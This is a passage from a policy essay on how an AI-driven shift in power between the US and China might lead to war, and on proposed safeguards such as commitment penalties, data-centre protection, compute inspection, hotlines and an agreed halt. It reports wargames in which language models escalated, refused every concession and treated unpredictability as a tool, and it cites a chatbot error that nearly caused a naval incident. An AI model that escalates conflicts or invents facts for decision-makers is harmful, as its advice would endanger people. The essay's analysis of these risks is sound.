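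Some scenarios put a declining power against a rising one. As power transition theory predicts, the rising side took more risks, and the declining side expressed concern about its global reputation. Claude, playing the declining side, wrote that it could not "appear weak in the face of nuclear pressure". These results may not support the theory, because the scenario described Claude's side as declining, and language models learn from text that includes much writing about declining powers. The models may have been reproducing the behavior expected of such a state.

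The instructions may also explain some of Gemini's recklessness. Payne compares Gemini to a madman because it was so erratic, and its output described its unpredictability as a tool. But the instructions gave one of the two leaders a reputation for being unpredictable, and Gemini sometimes played that leader.

Eight of the 30 options gave something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in the whole tournament. The models' mildest move was to return to their starting position, which they did in about 7% of their moves. Real leaders do make concessions, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The games also always produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for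 victory instead of a settlement. We can't use a simulation in which nobody gives anything up to estimate how often a crisis over AI would end in a deal.

### How far do the models resemble people?

Payne's experiment had no human players, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the design of the game. In the closest comparison, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same imaginary US-China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario had a large effect on them. They were also poor at adjusting to different kinds of opponent. In American war games from the Cold War, officials were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when they were losing.

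AI players also invent facts, sound confident when they are wrong, lose track of long games and change their answers when a question is reworded, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Their explanations may not describe how they reached a decision, which makes the reasoning in Payne's transcripts harder to interpret. The article argues that AI players should be compared with human players, who are also inconsistent, rather than with a perfect player.

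Repeating a game helps less with AI players than with human ones. When ten groups of officials play the same crisis, their personal quirks partly cancel out, but a model that plays it ten times will probably show any bias it learned in training every time. Payne's 21 games are therefore closer to a study of three players than of 42. Newer models have since overtaken all three and might behave quite differently.

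These experiments are more useful as tests of AI systems that might advise a government than as forecasts of what governments would do. Armed forces would have to test for factual mistakes as well as a preference for force, because a chatbot's factual mistake produced the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. They would also have to test more than one kind of crisis, because officials who had tried GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous.

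## What could keep an AI power shift from ending in war?

A declining state might attack because it distrusts its rival's promises, because it thinks an attack would succeed, or because it has misread what the rival is doing. Most proposals for preventing war address only one of these causes, and some make another worse.

### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them, even if AI gave it the power to. In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leading state sends a signal of its intentions, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't attack, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

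Suppose these made-up numbers: each side would lose 30 in a war, the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled, and an aggressive state would gain 50 by trampling it. Without any signal, the rival should attack if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the leading state is aggressive.

The leading state could try to prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice at the start. A restrained state would give up as much as 30 to avoid a war. But an aggressive one would give up as much as 80, because it would avoid the same war and gain 50 later. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would, so the rival couldn't tell from the sacrifice which kind of state it faces.

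A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the leading state would lose 60 in assets or reputation by dominating its rival, even an aggressive government would end up 10 worse off for doing so. But the penalty has to stay large after the power shift. If AI raised the gain from dominance to 500, a penalty of 60 would hardly matter. Other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish the leading state, and its own voters might not object to a broken promise that had made them richer.

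The government may also change. The United States signed a nuclear deal with Iran and other powers in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could start on now. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, which would make breaking a promise more politically damaging at home. The wording of the law would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered an attack by autonomous weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

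AI companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. But training doesn't yet make models follow these documents reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train the restriction away. Even a model that refused to help attack China might invent a material that engineers later used in a weapon.

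Patell and Guest's stronger mechanisms are much more speculative. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States trampled on a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To take them back by force, the United States would have to attack two countries at once. The host would need to be able to defy a dominant United States. The obvious candidates are China and Russia, but Washington restricts exports of its best chips to both.

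The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or missiles that disable themselves when they enter a rival's airspace. The rival would have to check that these limits worked and that the rest of the American arsenal was too weak to attack with.

Another idea is a device that would cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" clause of the Iran deal, which restored UN sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so the effect of the automatic penalty still depended on which governments were willing to apply it.

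Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and they are not sure it should. They don't expect milder measures to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample others. They are more hopeful about a rival with doubts. In the example, if the rival saw only an even chance that the United States would ever gain such an advantage, it should attack only if it thought the chance of American aggression was above 60%, rather than 30%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 70% to 50% would then prevent a war. If the rival expected to catch up, the measures would need to work only until it did.

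Patell and Guest argue that all this would be in the United States' own interest, because it would give up only the ability to trample its rivals and would lower its own risk of a terrible war. Some Americans might still see it as a concession to an adversary.

### Sharing the benefits or the control

The leading state could instead offer its rival a share of the gains from AI, such as a tenth of its extra income each year. But it could stop paying once it was strong enough, just as the rising state in the earlier example could break its promise to keep sharing a province's revenue.

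Chips or trained models delivered to the rival before the shift would be more reassuring, because the leading state could not easily take them back. Such a transfer would change the balance of power, as in the kind of bargain Chadefaux describes. But the rival could also use the chips or models for weapons, and every extra copy of a powerful model is another that terrorists might steal.

Some researchers would go further and share control of advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to concentrate this research in an international monopoly, modelled partly on the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to be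 vulnerable during the transition. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and did not want to lose its veto.

An AI version would lead to the same dispute over who gives up what first. It could also break down once it succeeded. If American and Chinese scientists built superintelligence together in Nevada, American soldiers could take over the laboratory that afternoon. Putting the laboratory in Switzerland would make a military takeover harder, but a scientist could still copy the model. Shared control would last only as long as neither country could run the system alone.

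Sharing safety research requires much less trust. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so both would gain if either found a way to prevent this. But sharing that research would do little to reassure a government that feared a superintelligence obedient to the United States.

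### Making an attack less tempting

A state can also discourage an attack without changing anyone's opinion of its intentions. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists three ways to do this: protecting the AI programme so that an attack looks unlikely to work, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more rewarding. The threat of retaliation is weakest against covert sabotage.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy focuses on protection and draws on developments that made the Cold War more stable. The name comes from nuclear forces that can "ride out" an attack and still retaliate. In the early 1950s, many American bombers stood on a few exposed bases, and a surprise attack might have destroyed them. The United States later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so its leaders had less reason to fire at the first warning.

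The AI counterpart would be an industry that could keep working after losing some of its data centres, along with defences against any AI-enabled weapons a rival developed. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open whichever way AI develops. They don't propose trying to win the race or slow it down.

Others have suggested ways to protect the industry. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for federal standards for the physical and digital security of AI data centres. It also calls for more data centres, so that others could take over if some failed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings for running AI models that would resist even another state's spies. Engineers would divide the computers into separate compartments and install equipment that lets data flow in only one direction.

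The main objection to protecting an AI programme is that the defences may make a rival more alarmed. Suppose the rival values stopping the programme at 50 and expects to lose 20 by attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. It should attack if the chance of success is above 40%. If new defences cut that chance from 60% to 30%, the rival should hold back. But if the rival also concludes from the defences that the programme is a bid for dominance, and now values stopping it at 80, the threshold falls to 25% and it should attack. It may also want to attack before the defences are finished.

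The alarm that protection causes probably depends on what a government protects. Beijing would worry much less about spare transformers for the power grid than about a training site inside a mountain. Secure data centres would also give China more reason to fear falling behind if they stopped it from stealing American models.

Protecting states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is more promising. A state that is sure its missiles would survive an attack has less reason to fear subjugation, and it can take steps to protect them without trusting anyone. China could build more submarines and mobile launchers. The United States could help by limiting the weapons that threaten China's ability to retaliate. In 1972, it and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences so that each could still retaliate.

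That arrangement also had its limits. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002, so China could not count on a new one to last. Washington might also see a larger Chinese arsenal as a threat and enlarge its own.

### Checking what a rival is doing

Governments could avoid some wars by finding out what their rivals are building. An agreement to limit weapons needs inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman therefore argue that an agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without making the inspected country much easier to attack, and often no such level exists.

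Iraq's experience shows that the fear is reasonable. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. AI inspectors would also learn things useful for planning an airstrike, such as where a country's most important data centres are and which power lines feed them.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is especially hard to bring under arms control. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because armies and companies use much the same AI for very different purposes. Inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets to tell those uses apart.

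One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would agree on distinct hardware, watermarks or safety procedures for military systems. Governments could encourage companies to join by paying more for approved products and excluding firms that broke the rules. This might reduce confusion about drones and targeting software. It would do less about the power shift that worries a declining state most, because a civilian model that automated AI research could cause that shift without carrying a military label.

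Another approach is to monitor only the large computing sites needed to train the most advanced models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the company keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to check whether the snapshots match the record.

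Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and is secretly using 10,000 of them for a forbidden model. Each randomly chosen chip would have a 1% chance of being one of the 10,000, so inspectors who checked 300 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

That calculation covers only the chips the inspectors know about. Patell and Guest point out that a worried rival has to believe both that the declared systems are harmless and that there are no undeclared ones. Ruling out undeclared systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Monitoring large sites could therefore delay superintelligence, perhaps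 for years, but probably could not enforce a permanent ban.

### Hotlines and human control

Simpler measures can reduce the risk of accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding or simulating attacks on each other. Neither agreement required the two sides to trust each other's long-term aims.

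A hotline may go unanswered in the crisis where it is most needed. China suspended defence contacts with the United States in August 2022, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. When contacts resumed in late 2023, the Carnegie Endowment noted that China tends to treat talking as a concession it can trade for something else. Carnegie expected the restored contacts to remove only a small part of the risk of a military clash.

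Governments can also promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, as Biden and Xi did in 2024. Neither side can inspect the software in the other's command centres, so the promise is mostly a statement of intent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. A large AI power shift would put the declining state under the same pressure to automate, and so to break its promise.

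Keeping people involved doesn't guarantee good judgement either, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks between the United States and China about AI began at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. The two governments met in Geneva the following year, but the talks stalled. Scholars from both countries kept meeting informally, and News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reports that they proposed an emergency hotline for AI accidents and shared tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons.

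Trump and Xi revived the official talks in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, 2026). They also agreed to seek "strategic stability", but Liu compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it (*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, 2026).

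The U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed at the White House in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

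The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hoped the United States and China would use their next summit to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and expected them to do so, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing the target to pressing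 a button.

These agreements could help prevent an accidental war. The governments have announced no limits on how fast either may develop AI or what it may do with a lead, and no inspections of data centres. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen summit.

Some analysts think the talks should stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and leaving export controls out of the negotiations. Talks like these are more likely to survive the next quarrel over Taiwan, but they would not reduce the commitment problem.

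### Resilience, sabotage or a halt

Mazarr combines several of these measures in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its data centres, power grid and society harder to disrupt, and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

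He offers this as an alternative to MAIM, which would deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, because it depends on each side being able to disable the other's programme by striking first. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with one country ahead in some fields and behind in others, and his plan depends on this. Each side would then have time to respond, and no single advance would leave it helpless. But if one country's AI made years of progress in a few months, a rival with well-protected data centres could still be hopelessly behind. His plan therefore seems the better one for a slow power shift, but it does not solve the problem that led Hendrycks and his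 co-authors to propose MAIM.

An agreed halt would address that problem directly, because no country could gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence if nobody built it. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues propose an agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. The moratorium game suggests that governments would sign only if they trusted each other enough, or were afraid enough of losing control of AI, to give up the chance of winning. In September 2026 Trump and Xi both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

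A halt would also have to hold up if a member cheated. If inspectors found a secret training site and the country refused to close it, the other members could resume their own programmes or attack the site. Resuming would restart the race with the cheating country ahead. Attacking would be much like carrying out MAIM's threat, though under a clearer rule and probably with more allies.

| | Resilient Equilibrium | MAIM | Agreed halt |
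|---|---|---|---|
| **What should prevent war** | An attack would achieve little | A bid for dominance would fail | Nobody gets superintelligence |
| **Data centres** | Dispersed and protected | Exposed to sabotage | Open to inspectors |
| **AI development** | Continues, roughly level | Continues up to a red line | Stops short of superintelligence |
| **Main danger** | One side suddenly pulls ahead | One side attacks too early | One side cheats in secret |

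Governments could not simply adopt all three approaches, because some of their measures conflict. Dispersing and hiding data centres makes them harder to sabotage but also harder to inspect. A promise never to attack a rival's AI programme would rule out using force against a country that broke a halt. If two rivals both invest to keep up, each may think the other is racing. Sharing chips to reassure China conflicts with the export controls the United States uses to stay ahead, and would also weaken a halt if the chips ended up at undeclared sites.

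Hotlines, joint safety research, human control of nuclear weapons and survivable nuclear forces are compatible with all three strategies, so governments could start on them before agreeing which strategy to follow. The order of the other steps matters more. If the United States spent five years hiding its data centres and then wanted a halt, it would have to show Chinese inspectors everything it had hidden and convince them that it had hidden nothing else.
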